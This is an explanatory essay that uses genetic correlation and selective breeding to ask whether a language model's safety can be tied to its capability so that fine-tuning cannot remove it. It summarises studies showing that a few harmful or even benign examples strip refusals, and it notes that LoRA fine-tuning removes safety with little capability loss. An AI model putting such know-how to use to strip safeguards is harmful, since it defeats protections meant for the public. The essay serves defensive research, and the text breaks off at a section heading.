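# Can coupling safety to capability stop fine-tuning from removing it? What pleiotropy and selection suggest

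## What would it mean to couple safety to capability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers want the model to be both capable and safe. Capability means general usefulness, which researchers measure with tests of knowledge, reasoning or skill. In research on fine-tuning, safety refers narrowly to trained dispositions, such as refusing to help build a bomb, and researchers measure it by how often a model complies with harmful requests.

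A model's capability and safety come largely from different stages of training, and the safety has proved easy to remove. Some researchers therefore want to couple the two, so that removing a model's safety also makes it less useful. Biologists have studied similar couplings for more than a century. One gene often affects several traits, which is called pleiotropy, and breeding for one of those traits also changes the others.

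### Where capability and safety come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns most of its chemistry, French and programming at this stage, along with a good deal about poisons and fraud, because the text covers those too.

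Post-training then turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer. Some of this adds capability, especially in mathematics and programming. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, and it is small compared with pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built research models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained the models on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in the main stage of post-training. That stage used 2.15 million example conversations, of which 150,000 dealt with safety.

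Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. As in earlier training, the algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that makes the desired answer more probable. The ordinary procedure doesn't identify the weights that matter for safety or protect them from change. Fine-tuning is benign when the person doing it doesn't intend to change the model's safety, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model on radiology reports. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that rewards behaviour safety training is meant to prevent. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data customers upload. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

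### How easily safety comes off

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that very little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a commercial OpenAI model, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. This raised the share of answers given the worst harmfulness grade from 1.8% to 88.8% on 330 test requests. Another ten examples, none of them toxic, taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. Under that persona, the rate rose from zero to 87.3%. Even fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

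Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, retrained all the weights of two mid-sized open models on just 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful compliance rose from 6% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero, but the same 100 examples then raised it to between 60% and 86%. Capability fell much less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama dropped from 69% to 55% and Qwen from 74% to 70%.

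The repair was just as easy, since ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal signals of a harmful request had survived, and that fine-tuning had disturbed a late step that turns those signals into a refusal. If they are right, safety in these models depends on a step that someone can disrupt or restore without changing much else, which is close to the opposite of coupling safety to capability. This may not hold for much larger models, which Guo and colleagues did not test.

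### The proposal

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that models' values are superficial because developers add them after building the capability. They want "models that couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values", and propose using existing models to rewrite the pretraining text. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, for example, a model would read a first-person narrator's account of sitting down to read it. The same narrator would appear throughout the corpus, learning values along with facts from teachers and relatives, and meeting simple material before hard dilemmas. They hope that knowledge and values learned together, from one point of view, will be hard to separate later.

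The paper presents this hypothesis as something to consider, without an experiment. The last step is doubtful because a model can learn two things from the same page and still store them in a way that lets later training change one without changing the other.

Some evidence supports the weaker idea that what a model learns early in training lasts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. Tice and colleagues tested the idea directly. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, and then gave their models questions with one aligned and one misaligned course of action. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with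 a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was still 34% for models trained without the added documents and 9% for those trained with them.

A model trained on documents about *misbehaving* AI also came out of post-training less misaligned than the ordinary one, which complicates those figures. More importantly, behaviour can persist without being coupled to capability. The ordinary model had no such documents and scored about as well on capability tests or slightly better, so its skills did not depend on the good behaviour. These results also don't show whether deliberately removing that behaviour would damage the skills.

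Versions of the proposal have circulated on internet forums too. The post *We can do better than DoWhatIMean (inextricably kind AI)* asks for "a means to strongly couple capabilities and benevolence", so that a thief who stole the code, the data or even the team could not build anything malicious with them. Its author admitted to having no good idea how to do this, and added in February 2024 that it may be impossible. One commenter gave the main reason for doubt: every plausible recipe for a kind AI looks easy to modify into a recipe for an unkind one. I̶n̶d̶e̶e̶d̶

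The objection is hard to answer when the thief has the whole training recipe and can afford to train from scratch. It is weaker when the thief has only the finished weights and a small budget, as is usual in fine-tuning.

*Making alignment a law of the universe* observes that capabilities tend to correct themselves. For example, arithmetic is useful for so many tasks that a model lacking it will tend to acquire it. Good behaviour has no such support, so small faults in it persist. The post proposes coupling safety to capability by changing the training data until behaving well helps the model with its ordinary task of prediction, much as knowing about gravity does. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) and *SDD* (2025) leave the original training data unchanged and, in different ways, train the model directly so that harmful fine-tuning carries a penalty.

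### Genes, traits and white cats

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as instructions, usually for making a protein, and it can come in several versions. A trait is any observable characteristic of an organism, such as coat colour or hearing. In pet cats, one version of a single gene produces an all-white coat. The gene acts on pigment cells, which the inner ear also needs to work, so many white cats are deaf from birth, especially those with blue eyes.

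Suppose a breeder wants white kittens and picks white parents in every generation. This is selection, in which some animals leave more offspring than others because of a trait they have. Selection needs heritable variation, meaning genetic differences that animals pass to their young. Breeding from a cat that is white only because it rolled in flour would not make white kittens more common. Deafness also becomes more common, although the breeder didn't select for it, because the same version of a gene causes both white fur and deafness. When one gene affects more than one trait, this is called pleiotropy.

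Linkage can look like pleiotropy. If the deafness came from a separate gene close to the coat gene on the same chromosome, kittens would usually inherit the two together. But chromosomes swap segments when the body makes eggs and sperm, a process called recombination, and occasionally a swap would fall between the two genes. Eventually a white kitten with good hearing would be born, and the breeder could start a new line from it.

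Swapping genes can't separate two effects of a single gene, such as white fur and deafness in cats. The effects separate only if the gene itself changes or other genes alter how strongly it affects the ear. A pleiotropic coupling can still be partial, since some white cats hear normally. Geneticists record how strongly traits vary together in a table called the G-matrix.

### The fine-tuner as breeder

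A breeder who wants white cats that can hear has a harder task, because deafness is now an unwanted trait attached to a wanted one. Someone who fine-tunes a model to comply with harmful requests is in the same position, since they want to keep the capability and remove the refusals. The training data and scoring rule determine which changes to the model survive, just as the breeder's choices determine which cats reproduce.

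The ordinary customer has nothing against safety but does nothing to keep it, more like a breeder who looks only at coats and never tests hearing. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a set of maths problems that breaks a model's guardrails. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of one model, Qwen3-8B, as they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights drifted steadily in the same direction as they would have under training on harmful data. Safety declined only moderately at first, so a short test could easily have missed the later collapse, which came when the drift had already slowed.

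One weakness of the comparison is that a breeder works with a population and has to wait for a kitten with the right traits, whereas a fine-tuner has a single model and an algorithm that calculates a useful change to every weight at once. Fine-tuning might therefore quickly break a coupling that a cat breeder would struggle for decades to break.

### Three meanings of "durable"

A coupling between safety and capability could be called durable if it slows the removal of safety, if removing safety also reduces capability, or if it prevents removal altogether. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

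Slowing is the easiest to define. Let *h(t)* be a model's harmfulness after *t* steps of harmful fine-tuning, such as the share of harmful requests it complies with, and let φ be the highest level the developer will accept. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines weak resistance as keeping *h(t)* at or below φ for some large number of steps. A coupling is durable in this sense if it takes more steps or more examples to make *h(t)* exceed φ than in a similar model without the coupling. Slowing may be enough for benign fine-tuning, because the customer stops once the model does its job.

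Guo and colleagues' results show what slowing looks like, though they did not deliberately couple safety to capability. They repeated their experiment with LoRA, a method that takes less compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Llama's harmful compliance was only 2% after 100 harmless examples, but 45% after 5,000.

In the second sense, a coupling is durable if every practical way of removing safety either leaves the model much less useful or requires so much extra data and computing for repair that removal is no longer worthwhile. Henderson and colleagues set the threshold at the point where an adversary would rather start from scratch than use the protected model. Slow removal can still be inexpensive, since extra training steps on a small dataset may cost a few dollars.

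Coupling should be judged by the attack that removes safety with the least loss of capability, which may not be one the experimenter tried. When Guo and colleagues retrained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples, harmful compliance reached 71% and the MMLU score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But LoRA, on the same number of examples, produced 45% compliance with an MMLU score of 65%, only three points below the original. An attacker also need not accept any loss if an equally capable model without the coupling is free to download, because they can use that one instead.

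Prevention is the strongest claim. Rosati and colleagues call it strong resistance, meaning that *h(t)* stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains. For a coupling, this definition needs a small change, because a model that agrees to every harmful request is still of no use to the attacker if it can no longer write a coherent sentence. So a coupling prevents removal if no amount of fine-tuning yields a model that is both compliant and capable. This definition excludes training a new model from scratch, as Rosati and colleagues' does. One successful attack can refute a claim of prevention, but establishing it would take a proof, because nobody can try every attack.

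In all three senses, a coupling could block harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues' further conditions for a good defence include that the protected model should perform about as well as before and should still learn harmless tasks at about the usual speed. They treat the condition on learning as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But they warn that people with no harmful purpose would then have a reason to undo the defence. In the breeder's terms, many more people would be selecting against it.

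## How do genetic correlations change the response to selection?

In 1979, the geneticist Russell Lande published an equation that predicts how much breeding for one trait changes others. It combines the strength of selection on each trait with the G-matrix, the table of how traits vary together genetically. The same equation predicts how much a coupling between traits slows someone who wants to break it, and whether it stops them.

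### From parents to offspring

Suppose a breeder wants lighter mice, and let trait 1 be leg length and trait 2 be body weight. The mice differ partly because of genes and partly because of food, illness and luck. Only the genetic differences pass to the young, and some pass on unreliably because they depend on combinations of genes that break up in the next generation. Geneticists call the reliably inherited part of the variation additive.

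For easy arithmetic, suppose each trait has an additive genetic variance of 1 and everything else adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Suppose also that the genetic correlation between the traits, *r*, is 0.8, so gene versions that make a mouse heavier usually make its legs longer too. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* (Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues, 2014) estimated genetic correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 between body mass and shin bone length in laboratory mice.

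The breeder weighs every mouse and breeds only from the lightest fifth, which weigh about 2 units less than average. Half the variance in weight is genetic, so their young are 1 unit lighter than the previous generation. The young also have legs 0.8 units shorter, although the breeder did not select for leg length. Geneticists call this side effect a correlated response.

Lande's equation extends the calculation to any number of traits and any mixture of selection on them:

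Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the list of changes in the trait averages from one generation to the next. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, meaning how steeply breeding success rises or falls with that trait among animals that are alike in the others. In the example β is (0, −1), because a mouse's weight decides whether it breeds, and leg length makes no difference between mice of equal weight. G holds the additive variances of the traits on its diagonal and the covariances between them elsewhere. When both variances are 1, the covariance equals the correlation, so the equation becomes:

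change in leg length = 1 × β₁ + 0.8 × β₂

change in weight = 0.8 × β₁ + 1 × β₂

Each line adds the direct and correlated responses. Putting in 0 and −1 gives −0.8 for leg length and −1 for weight, as before.

The sign of the correlation matters as much as its size. At *r* = −0.8, the same cull would make legs longer by 0.8 units. A correlation can also speed up the response to selection. At *r* = 0.8, if the breeder selected on both traits with a strength of −1 each, both would fall by 1.8 units per generation, almost twice as fast as without the correlation.

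In the wild, nobody knows β in advance, and it is hard to infer from the survivors. Even when a breeder selects mice only for low weight, the lightest fifth also have shorter legs than average, by 1 unit if the overall correlation between the traits (from genes and everything else) is 0.5. An observer might therefore think the breeder was also selecting for short legs. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, gave biologists a way to separate direct selection on a trait from the effect of its correlation with other traits, using measurements from a single generation. Their formula is β = P⁻¹s, where *s* lists the average differences between the selected animals and the whole population, here (−1, −2) for leg length and weight, and P is the table of overall variances and covariances. Multiplying by the inverse of P removes the part of the leg difference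 that follows from weight, giving β = (0, −1).

The method only separates traits that someone has measured. If the breeder was choosing mice with small appetites but nobody recorded appetite, the calculation would attribute the effect to weight. According to Svensson (2023), the 1983 paper prompted many field studies, as well as philosophical and statistical criticisms that biologists still debate.

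### Holding one trait still

Now suppose the breeder wants lighter mice with legs as long as before. She also has to select for longer legs, just strongly enough to cancel the correlated response. The first line of the equation shows that β₁ must be +0.8, because 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The second line then gives a weight change of 0.8 × 0.8 − 1 = −0.36, so the mice still get lighter, but at 36% of the earlier speed.

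She can come close to this by scoring each mouse as 0.8 times its leg length minus its weight, and breeding from the top fifth. Most light mice are light because they are small all over, so they no longer score well. The high scorers are light for their leg length, and mice vary less in this than in weight overall. Among mice with the same genes for leg length, the genetic variance of weight is only 0.36.

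When both variances are 1, weight falls at 1 − *r*² times the speed it would with no correlation. Moderate correlations therefore slow the fall only a little. Weight falls at 75% of full speed when *r* = 0.5, 19% when *r* = 0.9, and about 2% when *r* = 0.99. It stops falling only at *r* = 1, when mice with the same genetic leg length all have the same genetic weight, so the breeder has no genetic differences in weight to select among them.

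Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, call this quantity conditional evolvability, which is how much a trait responds to one unit of selection when certain other traits cannot change. They distinguish it from ordinary evolvability, which allows the other traits to change. For the weight of these mice, evolvability is 1 and conditional evolvability is 0.36. Evolvability here is the genetic variance of weight, whatever the correlation, whereas conditional evolvability also depends on which other traits are held fixed.

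The breeder does not need to work out the 0.8, because stabilising selection, which favours a middle value, can supply it. Hansen and Houle point out that conditional evolvability also describes the response of the first trait once stabilising selection on the second comes into balance with the push on the first. Suppose stabilising selection favours the original leg length, with a pull that grows by 0.1 for each unit by which legs fall short. Under a constant push of −1 on weight, the legs shorten until they are 8 units short and the pull reaches 0.8. Leg length then stays constant, and weight falls by 0.36 per generation. If the pull grew twice as fast with each unit, the legs would settle only 4 units short, but weight would end up falling at the same rate.

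If fine-tuning obeyed the same equation, a correlation of 0.8 between safety and capability would slow the removal of safety to about a third of its speed without the correlation, but a careful attacker would lose no capability.

### Easy and hard directions

We can picture the equation by plotting each mouse as a point, with its genetic leg length on the horizontal axis and its genetic weight on the vertical axis. With no correlation the points form a round cloud, but with a correlation of 0.8 they form a long, narrow ellipse that runs from light mice with short legs to heavy mice with long ones. The genetic variance is 1 + *r*, or 1.8, along the ellipse and 1 − *r*, or 0.2, across it, so nine-tenths of the variation is in overall size.

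*Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance* (Schluter, 1996) calls the direction in which a population has the most genetic variance gmax. A population evolves easily in this direction, and its response to selection in other directions tends to bend towards it. When the breeder selects on weight alone, which is straight down the page, the population moves at an angle of 39 degrees to that direction, close to the long axis of the ellipse. Schluter found that closely related species of fish, birds and mice differed mostly in directions near gmax, even after millions of years. This suggests that the effect can last, though the same natural selection could have shaped both the species and their genetic variation.

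Light mice with long legs and heavy mice with short ones lie in the hard direction, across the ellipse. At *r* = 0.8, the variance in this direction is 0.2, one-ninth of the variance along gmax. At *r* = 0.99, it falls to 0.01, or 1/199 of the variance along gmax. A breeder who measured only one trait at a time would miss this decline, because leg length and weight would each still have a variance of 1.

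How much a genetic correlation matters therefore depends on the direction of selection. In *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies*, Teplitsky, Tarka and colleagues (2014) estimated that genetic correlations reduced the predicted speed of adaptation in wild birds by an average of 28%, because selection mostly acted across rather than along the main axis of variation, which was body size.

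### Many weak correlations

Genetic constraints can be strong even when every pairwise correlation is moderate. Suppose animals divide a fixed supply of energy between growth, fat and offspring, and they differ genetically in how they divide it but not in the total. If the three uses are equally variable, each pair has a genetic correlation of −0.5. Holding any one of them constant still leaves 75% of the genetic variance in each of the others. But holding both growth and fat constant also fixes the amount left for offspring, so its conditional evolvability is zero.

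With more traits, even weaker correlations can halt the response to selection. Via and Lande (1985), in *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, repeat a rule from the animal geneticist Gordon Dickerson that when selection favours an increase in all of *n* traits at once, an average correlation of −1/(*n* − 1) can halt the response. For eleven traits, that is only −0.1. Any two of them look almost independent, since holding one constant leaves 99% of the variance in the other. But if all eleven are equally variable and every correlation is −0.1, they cannot all increase, because their sum has no heritable variation.

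When several traits are held constant, Hansen and Houle's general formula replaces *r*² with the squared multiple correlation, which is the share of a trait's genetic variance that the held traits together predict. Adding another held trait can only raise that share or leave it unchanged. They applied the formula to the wing of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, using its vein pattern to measure 20 independent dimensions of shape, and asked how easily selection could turn it into the wing of each of seven other species. When they ruled out movement in every other direction, between 8% and 44% of the evolvability remained. All 20 dimensions had some heritable variation.

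This matters for coupling because capability consists of many traits. A model's safety might be almost unrelated to its French, arithmetic or programming individually, yet still be hard to change if all three must stay exactly as they are. But the constraint applies only to skills that someone insists on keeping. An attacker who wants help with chemistry and doesn't care about French can let the model's French get worse, and regain some of the speed at which fine-tuning removes safety.

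### The dip and the recovery

So far the breeder has selected in one direction indefinitely. Usually selection has a target and weakens as the population approaches it. Suppose the ideal mouse is 10 units lighter than the present average but has the same leg length. Let selection on each trait be 0.01 times its distance from the ideal, and keep the same G-matrix with *r* = 0.8.

At the start the legs are already ideal, so all the selection is on weight, with a strength of −0.1. In the first generation weight falls by 0.1 and leg length by 0.08, which moves the legs away from their ideal length. As the legs get shorter, selection to lengthen them grows, while selection to reduce weight weakens because the mice are getting lighter. After about 140 generations the legs are about 3.4 units too short and the mice are still 4.2 units too heavy. Selection to lengthen the legs is then 0.8 times as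 strong as selection to reduce weight, the same ratio that kept leg length constant in the earlier example.

As selection on weight keeps weakening, direct selection on leg length then outweighs the correlated response, and the legs grow longer again while weight continues to fall. After about 800 generations, both traits are within 1 unit of the ideal. Without the correlation, weight would have come that close in about 230 generations, and leg length would never have changed. The final averages are the same in both cases, so they don't show that the legs were ever short.

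The two stages correspond to the two axes of the ellipse. The population first moves quickly along the easy axis, where the variance is 1.8, and loses both weight and leg length. It then creeps across, where the variance is 0.2, turning small mice into light mice with normal legs. A stronger correlation makes the first stage more damaging and the second much longer, as Lande's equation gives for the same target and the same strength of selection:

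| Genetic correlation | Speed of weight loss with legs held still | Deepest fall in leg length | Generations until weight is within 1 unit of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 330 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 3.4 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 1,600 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0, permanently | never |

Via and Lande found the same pattern in a model of insects living on two kinds of plant. They treated one trait as two correlated traits, its value on the old plant and its value on the new one. In one of their examples, the insects start at 37 on the old plant, where the ideal is 40, and at 27 on the new plant, where the ideal is 50. With a correlation of 0.75, adaptation to the new plant pushes the value on the old plant past 40 to about 46 before it comes back down. The insects' fitness on the old plant falls for a while, even though their average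 fitness across the two plants rises in every generation.

How much the legs shorten also depends on how strongly selection acts on their length. In the mouse example, selection on leg length was as strong as selection on weight. If it were ten times weaker, the legs would shorten by 6.7 units instead of 3.4, and would take about 6,000 generations to come back within 1 unit. If it were ten times stronger, they would shorten by only 0.7 units. If selection didn't act on leg length at all, the legs would end up 8 units shorter and stay there, because a light mouse with short legs would be as fit as any other light mouse.

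The dip makes couplings easy to misjudge. An experimenter who stopped after 140 generations would conclude from the measurements that the mice cannot lose weight without losing leg length. That would be true of those mice at that moment. Similarly, a model that loses skill early in an attack on its safety might regain it if training continues on data that reward the skill.

### When the delay becomes permanent

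Evolution stops only when Δz is zero for every trait. If G is non-singular, meaning that every combination of traits has some heritable variation, then Gβ is zero only where β is zero. On a fitness landscape with a single peak, β is zero only at the peak. A population that keeps the same non-singular G therefore stops only there, and in Via and Lande's model every step raises its average fitness. The correlation makes the population's path curved and longer but doesn't change where it ends.

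A singular G changes this, because at least one combination of traits has no heritable variation. In the mouse example this happens at *r* = 1, where leg length and weight fall together, unit for unit, until the legs are 5 units too short and the mice 5 units too heavy. Selection is still strong at that point (+0.05 on leg length and −0.05 on weight), but the direct and correlated responses cancel exactly in both traits. The population stays there as long as G doesn't change. The same thing happens without any correlation when one trait runs out of genetic variation.

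A correlation of 0.99 therefore differs in kind from a correlation of 1, although nobody could reliably tell the two apart by measuring a few hundred animals. In practice, a near-singular G can be enough to keep a population from its ideal. Via and Lande note that a population with a very high correlation may evolve so slowly that the ideal moves before the population reaches it. At *r* = 0.99, a change in climate or diet every few thousand generations would keep the mice from ever getting close.

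All this assumes that G stays the same while the averages change. Via and Lande justified this by assuming weak selection and a large population, in which new mutations replace the variation that selection uses up. A follow-up, *Evolution of genetic variability in a spatially heterogeneous environment*, found the assumption reasonable unless genetic correlations are extremely high or the population is often disturbed. The first exception is a problem here because the longest predicted delays occur when correlations are extremely high.

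If a fitness landscape has several peaks, a genetic correlation can permanently affect where a population ends up, even when G is not singular. Suppose mice do equally well if they are 10 units lighter with legs of the present length, or 7 units lighter with legs 7 units shorter. The second peak lies along gmax. Schluter explains that a population selected toward both peaks will tend to go to the one nearest that axis. Once the mice are there, they could reach the other peak only by first becoming less fit. Selection does not move a population toward lower fitness, so removing the correlation afterwards would not bring the longer legs back.

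Finally, the target itself can contain a coupling. Via and Lande mention the case where making its two trait values differ harms an organism, and expect the population to settle somewhere between the separate ideals and a point where the values are equal. Similarly, having legs too long for its body might harm a mouse. Selection would then favour a matching combination of the traits, which geneticists call correlational selection, and even a breeder with unlimited genetic variation could not produce a light, long-legged mouse free of that harm. Aydin and colleagues hope for models that could not function without their values, which would require this type of coupling. The uncoupled version would work badly however anyone reached it, whereas a correlation in G only slows some changes.

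## Have genetic correlations held populations back?

Lande's equation implies that a genetic correlation below 1 delays a population's adaptation but does not prevent it. Biologists have tested this by breeding animals or plants in the direction that a correlation makes hard, and by comparing living species to see whether evolution has kept to the easy directions. Most of the breeding experiments have succeeded, some within a few generations, but some groups of species have kept to the easy directions for 40 million years or more.

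### Breeding against a correlation

Marchini and colleagues ran an experiment close to the imaginary one with light, long-legged mice. In two separate lines of laboratory mice, they bred from animals whose shin bones were long for their body mass. After 14 generations, the shin bones were 9% to 13% longer than those of randomly bred mice, and the animals weighed the same. Within the two lines, the bones lengthened by about 10%, less than the 15% and 13% that Lande's equation had predicted. Much of the shortfall may come from a few generations in which both shin length and body mass fell, probably because of conditions in the mouse rooms.

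This was a fairly mild test, because with genetic correlations of 0.40 and 0.48, leg length should still evolve at about four-fifths of its normal speed when body mass is held constant. But Marchini and colleagues note that most earlier experiments of this kind, on organisms including wild radishes, beetles and fruit flies, also produced change at right angles to the direction the correlation favours, despite strong correlations.

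The two sexes of a species are also coupled, because they share nearly all their genes. A gene version that enlarges one sex usually enlarges the other. Yet *No degradation of temperature-mediated phenotypic plasticity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that the size difference between the sexes changed substantially in fruit flies after 287 generations of artificial selection on body size.

The clearest failure comes from the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, whose wings carry a row of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) selected on two eyespots at a time for ten generations. In some lines they selected both eyespots in the same direction, making both larger or both blacker. In others they selected them in opposite directions, for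 example by favouring butterflies with one large eyespot and one small. They did this separately for size and colour (the relative widths of the black and gold rings), with two replicate lines for each direction.

The genetic correlation between the two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, so Lande's equation predicts that colour would separate somewhat more slowly than size. Size separated easily. Within ten generations, some butterflies had combinations of large and small eyespots not seen in the starting population, and size changed about as fast for a given amount of selection as when both eyespots changed in the same direction. But colour hardly separated. It changed about a sixth as fast as when both eyespots changed in the same direction, some lines showed no significant response, and no new combinations appeared.

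Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the wing develops. A small group of cells at the centre of each eyespot releases a chemical signal, whose strength sets the eyespot's size. Each eyespot has its own signal source, which genes can adjust separately. The colour of a ring depends on how sensitive the surrounding cells are to the signal, and that sensitivity seems to be the same across a large area of wing. To test this, they damaged a patch of developing wing where no eyespot normally forms, which makes an extra one appear. The extra eyespot was more gold in butterflies bred for gold eyespots than in those bred for black ones, although nobody had selected on that part of the wing. Wild species of *Bicyclus* also fit the explanation, since many have eyespots of different sizes on one wing surface but not of different colour composition.

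Another possible explanation is estimation error. The colour correlation had a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could have been well above 0.9, in which case the equation would predict very slow separation. Either way, the experimenters could not tell from the measured correlations which coupling would hold. The same would be true of a measured correlation between safety and capability in a language model if nobody knew what inside the model produced it.

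### Why the average effect is close to nothing

Breeders in these experiments deliberately chose a hard direction, whereas natural selection might just as well favour an easy one. In *How much do genetic covariances alter the rate of adaptation?*, Agrawal and Stinchcombe (2009) collected published G-matrices and estimates of selection, then calculated how fast fitness should rise in each population with the covariances included and with all of them set to zero. According to Teplitsky and colleagues, the data came from 45 studies of plants and animals. Agrawal and Stinchcombe found no net tendency for covariances to slow adaptation, though they warned that the data were of mixed quality.

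The effects of genetic correlations can average out to about 1 even when the effect in each case is large. Take the mice with a genetic correlation of 0.8, and suppose selection acts equally strongly on both traits. Fitness rises 1.8 times as fast as it would without the correlation if light mice with short legs do best, but only 0.2 times as fast if light mice with long legs do. The average of the two is exactly 1.

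Individual studies have found both slower and faster adaptation. In contrast to the slowdown in wild birds, *Introduced populations of ragweed show as much evolutionary potential as native populations* reports that covariances sped up predicted adaptation in a common weed. The predicted rate was about 1.5 times as fast in most of the six populations studied, and about three times as fast in one population from West Virginia.

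Both effects can occur in a single species. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments on field mustard, *Brassica rapa*. In one, breeders selected for tall or short plants over three generations. In the other, bumblebees or hoverflies pollinated the plants for nine generations, so the plants that attracted them left more seed. Zu and colleagues followed 16 traits: plant height, three measures of flower size and 12 scent compounds. They used the G-matrix to split each predicted change into a direct and a correlated response.

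Three of the scents became stronger under bumblebee pollination even though direct selection acted against them. They were correlated with other traits that the bees favoured, and this indirect effect outweighed the direct selection. Under hoverfly pollination, the plants evolved at an angle of 83 degrees to the direction that selection favoured, where 90 degrees would mean no progress in that direction. Their angle to gmax, the direction of greatest genetic variance, was smaller, at 54 degrees. Some predictions were also wrong. Flowers in the lines bred for short plants were expected to shrink along with the stems, but they grew.

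A positive correlation between safety and capability always makes removing a model's safety while keeping its capability the hard direction of change. The average over all these populations is therefore not relevant to someone attempting it, and the butterflies and Marchini and colleagues' Longshanks mice are better guides.

### A change that did not last

An experiment on fruit-fly wings also followed the flies after selective breeding stopped. It concerned a vein called L2, which meets the front edge of the wing. The length of this vein increases very regularly with wing size. In the starting population, a female whose wings were 10% larger than another's had an L2 vein about 10.9% longer. The figure is similar across 111 species of fruit flies and their relatives, whose lineages separated at least 50 million years ago.

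The experimenters wanted to change the slope of this relation, but they couldn't measure a slope in a single fly, which has only one wing size and one vein length. So to make the slope steeper, they bred from large flies with long veins and small flies with short veins. To make it flatter, they bred from large flies with short veins and small flies with long ones. In each generation they kept the best 20 of 100 flies of each sex, taking care not to change the average wing size.

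After 26 generations, a 10% increase in wing size lengthened the vein by 14.2% in females of the steep lines and by 7.8% in those of the flat lines. These slopes were at the edges of the range found among all 111 species. So a relation that had barely changed in tens of millions of years shifted a long way in about a year's worth of fly generations. When the experimenters stopped selecting, the slopes began moving back towards the original value within a few generations. Several generations later, much of the change had gone, though the steep and flat lines still differed.

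Recombination could have caused some of this. Selection can bring together gene versions for large wings and long veins in the same flies, which makes the slope steeper without making any of those versions more common. Once selection stops, recombination separates them again. The experimenters had tried to prevent these combinations from building up by mating large flies with small ones. They estimated that the combinations could account for at most 20% of the response in males and 14% in females, although both figures were very uncertain.

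A second set of lines makes it unlikely that the new wings worked badly and that flies with more normal wings therefore left more young. In these lines, the experimenters changed the length of the vein at any given wing size but did not change the slope. Seven generations of selection made the vein 8.5% longer in some lines and 6.5% shorter in others. These wings were further from the original shape than those in the slope lines, yet they moved back by less than 0.15% per generation over the next 16 generations without selection. Flies in small vials evidently did well enough with oddly shaped wings.

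By elimination, the gene versions that changed the slope probably also harmed some other trait, which nobody measured. While the experimenters chose the parents, their selection outweighed the harm. When they stopped, only selection against the harm remained, and it pushed the slope back. On this account, pleiotropy did not prevent the slope from changing, but keeping the change required continued selection.

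The reasoning is by elimination, and no one has identified the trait that suffered. The data were also noisy, with slopes fluctuating from one generation to the next, even in the unselected controls. The lines selected for steep and flat slopes clearly differed from each other, but neither clearly differed from the controls.

A further test suggests that the breeding altered only a late stage of wing growth and left the old relation intact. The experimenters took larvae from the selected lines and withheld food for the last two days of their development, when they normally grow fastest. The slopes of the steep and flat lines differed by 0.27 in well-fed flies but by only 0.02 in their starved siblings, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In separate populations where half the larvae were starved in every generation, selection on the slope produced no response.

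An attacker who fine-tunes the refusals out of a model could similarly damage skills that the attacker never tested. The reversal seen in flies is less likely to happen in models, because flies with harmful genes leave fewer offspring in every generation, whereas a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

### Millions of years in one direction

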